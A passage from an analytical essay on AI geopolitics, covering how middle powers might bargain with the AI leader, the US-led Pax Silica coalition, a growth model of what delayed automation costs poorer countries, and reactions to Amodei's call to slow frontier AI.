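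Members of a joint AI project could avoid some of this by starting before anyone had a decisive lead. They could put the computers in several countries and require several governments to approve each large training run, with engineers from every member on site. These rules would hold as long as the leader needed the shared computers. The leader could get around them by secretly building a second project, so the other members would need the right to inspect its data centers too.

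### What middle powers have to bargain with

Most rich countries, including France, Japan and South Korea, do not build the most advanced AI. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment, argued in June 2026 that by default these middle powers will suffer the disruption AI causes without controlling the systems or earning much from them. He expects them to fall further behind because American companies use their best models to build the next ones, and because rivals will find it harder to copy models that companies no longer release widely. Even if Europeans grew richer, he says, they might become unable to refuse an American demand for land or a military base.

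Other countries have things the leader needs. The Netherlands has ASML, and South Korea makes the fast memory that AI chips use. Japan and much of Europe are good at the physical work that turns a discovery into a product, such as testing medicines and building production lines. Explosive growth could make such suppliers more powerful for a time. If the leader's output doubles every year, a six-month delay leaves it with 29 percent less output for as long as that growth lasts, so it should be willing to pay a great deal to avoid one. But it would also have a strong reason to learn to make what it was buying.

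Leicht therefore wants middle powers to stop foreign buyers from acquiring their best industrial firms cheaply. He also suggests that they build data centers quickly and rent them to American AI companies, on condition that any model sold in the United States is also sold to them. He wants these deals to be with companies, because a company with billions of dollars invested abroad would lobby Washington to keep access open. That lobbying would help sway a hesitant government but might not stop a determined one. The National's *US expands Pax Silica consortium's AI footprint* (2026) reports that in June 2026 the Commerce Department made Anthropic cut off every foreign national, including those living in the United States, from its newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5.

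Leicht thinks the middle powers' surest protection is to build a frontier model together. He puts the cost at about $500 billion over four years, rising by $100 billion for every six months they wait. Spread over the four years, the $500 billion is about half a percent of the combined yearly output of the European Union, Japan, Britain, Canada and Australia. The project would need some three million advanced Nvidia chips, and Washington could refuse to let Nvidia sell them. To get them, the partners might have to threaten to withhold ASML's machines or Korean memory chips. Leicht thinks the project probably won't happen, because no finance ministry wants to borrow so much for something with no obvious customers.

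European leaders have begun to worry about dependence but are not spending on that scale. At a conference in Paris in December 2026, Ursula von der Leyen, the head of the European Commission, complained that both the United States and China had restricted access to advanced technology. Eight large companies there, including ASML and the French AI developer Mistral, promised joint projects, and 80 companies proposed about 30 more worth just over €3 billion in total, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *8 firms back projects to help EU compete in AI race* (2026). That sum is less than 1 percent of Leicht's estimate.

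### Pax Silica

The United States already leads a coalition of the kind Leicht favors, called Pax Silica, in which partners supply what they are good at. It began on December 12, 2025, when American officials signed a declaration with Japan, South Korea, Australia, Singapore, Israel and Britain, according to the Hudson Institute (2026). Qatar and the United Arab Emirates followed. By June 2026 it had 24 members, and 35 countries had endorsed a looser statement on AI, according to IANS's *AI security* (2026). Taiwan, which makes most of the best chips, takes part without having signed, according to Mondaq's *A Pax Silica Cheat Sheet For Business Cocktails And Other Occasions*.

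Signers of the *Pax Silica Declaration* agree to reduce "excessive dependencies" and to cooperate in protecting sensitive technology. In return, they will "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to everything from minerals to the most advanced models. The declaration is not a treaty, sets no quantities or deadlines, and creates no way to settle disputes. The June order therefore did not violate it, although the order cut off citizens of countries that Washington was calling trusted partners. Jacob Helberg, the State Department official who runs the initiative, said caution about releasing the most advanced models was meant to protect friendly countries from attack.

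Members of Pax Silica hope for different things. The UAE offers energy and money and wants American chips (Varghese, *UAE joins US-led Pax Silica alliance to secure AI, chip supply chains*). When it joined, President Trump was threatening a 25 percent tariff on countries that trade with Iran, as the UAE does, so membership did not protect it from pressure over other matters. The Atlantic Council's *Three elements Trump's 'Pax Silica' needs to succeed* describes the initiative as more transactional than the Biden administration's policies and less intent on restricting access to advanced AI. Others see a "club" whose members could cut outsiders off from semiconductors, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2026).

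So far the members have announced more than they have built. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica fund, and it offered up to $50 million for a system to verify and speed up cargo, beginning in Panama. Bureaucracy Times, in *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains* (2026), could not establish how much of the $250 million Congress had approved or the department had spent, and by mid-November it had not confirmed a winner for the Panama award. Stanford University is helping to design a manufacturing curriculum. A 4,000-acre industrial hub in the Philippines would be the first site to open. Local opponents say it would displace farmers and fishers, and Manila had not yet signed the framework agreement in November, according to *Greta Thunberg joins opposition to Pax Silica ahead of Philippines' signing* (2026). In *The Purpose and Promise of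 Pax Silica*, Bean still considers the initiative the best-placed of its kind, but warns that it will fail to keep partners away from China unless they see clear benefits.

On November 15, the United States and nine other members signed a second declaration in San Francisco. They defined the technologies and infrastructure they want to protect, including ports and power supplies, but did not agree on a common list of export controls. They also agreed to set up working groups, and Tulsa Today's *Secure Foundations* (2026) lists the five proposed subjects. According to 观察者网's *美国联合9国签署AI供应链安全宣言，欧盟准备跟进* (2026), the Financial Times expected Germany, Sweden, the Netherlands and the European Commission to sign that week, although some EU members feared that Washington's broad rules would limit their freedom to regulate. *Beijing Bristles As US, 9 Allies Sign AI Supply Chain Pact* (Tseng, 2026)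 reports that China's foreign ministry objected to "exclusive groupings" in AI.

Of the proposals above, Pax Silica most resembles the entente, but it does not require its members to be democracies and includes Qatar and the UAE, which are monarchies. Partners that make chips or equipment can protect themselves by threatening to cut off supply, while the rest depend on American goodwill.

### What poorer countries lose by waiting

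Few of the world's poorest countries have anything comparable to bargain with. A model that a grantmaker at Coefficient Giving, where Binder also works, published in 2026 estimates what a delay in adopting AI would cost them. It divides an economy into tasks, a fraction f of which machines do. Output is

Y = (K/f)^f · (L/(1−f))^(1−f)

where K is capital and L is labor. As f rises, growth depends more on machines, which investment can multiply, and less on workers. In the central case, rich economies take 15 years to automate fully and then grow by 18 percent a year. Poorer countries follow the same path ten years later.

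The delay has several causes. Poor countries pay more to borrow, often lack reliable electricity, and have more farming and mining, which AI automates later than office work. Low wages also contribute to it, as they did for Indian cotton mills. A robot that costs $50,000 a year saves money if it replaces a worker paid $65,000 in Seattle, but loses $48,000 a year if it replaces one paid $2,000 in Malawi. If machines cost ten times as much relative to wages in the poor country as in the rich one, and their price halves every three years, the delay is about ten years.

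By the end of the 25 years, average income in the developing world outside China is about a fifth of what it would have been without the delay. A simple formula reproduces this figure. If full automation adds b to the yearly growth rate and the delay is D years, the late adopter ends up with a fraction e^(−bD) of the income it could have had:

| Extra growth from full automation | 5-year delay | 10-year delay | 15-year delay |
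|---|---|---|---|
| 3 points | 86% | 74% | 64% |
| 8 points | 67% | 45% | 30% |
| 16 points | 45% | 20% | 9% |

The central case corresponds to about 16 points. If economists who expect little extra growth are right, the loss is small. The model assumes that robots can do most physical work, that poor countries eventually automate as fully as rich ones, and that trade makes no difference. Its author admits that some countries might never finish automating, as many never finished earlier industrial revolutions, which would make the loss larger. Trade would probably reduce the loss, because automation would increase demand for minerals. In every case, people in poor countries still become richer, but more slowly than in the scenario used for comparison.

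In the model, each year taken off the delay is worth $42.6 trillion in today's money, about 200 times what rich governments gave in aid in 2024. A leader could therefore offer poorer countries far more by shortening the delay than by giving them cash. But access to an AI model would not be enough, because the delay comes mostly from the cost of machines and power. The leader would have to finance power plants and robots, which have the advantage that it could not easily take them back.

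### Asking rivals to slow down

If AI advanced more slowly, rivals would stay strong enough to hold the leader to its side of a bargain for longer, so its other promises would be easier to believe.

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, called for a slower pace for a different reason. He feared that AI was improving faster than developers could learn to control it. He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that companies in democratic countries agree on limits, and that democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones as far as they can verify compliance. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, reports that Amodei also asked Washington not to sell advanced chips or chipmaking equipment to China.

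Neither government welcomed the plan. Trump called efforts to slow AI part of a "SICK conspiracy" that could let China move ahead, according to KPBS's *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO's call to curb China's AI development* (2026). A Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt AI governance. China Daily, a state newspaper, compared the plan to a club that wrote its rules before announcing its guest list, according to Tom's Hardware's *Chinese state media counters Anthropic's call to put brakes on AI development*. The essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei more generally for ignoring the security dilemma, in which one country's defensive steps look like aggression to another.

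Leicht explains American reluctance by arguing that the United States would lose more from an equal slowdown. It has bet on reaching AGI first, while China would go on improving its chips and spreading AI through its industry. China would then have to offer something in return. But Amodei's plan asks China to accept a slower pace and a continuing shortage of chips. Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute told NPR that Beijing would ask what cooperation looks like on those terms.

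The two governments could trade in small steps, with a limited number of chips for each round of inspections. Either could stop if the other cheated, without having lost much. But the United States has since tightened its chip rules, and its talks with China have dealt with testing and incident reports.
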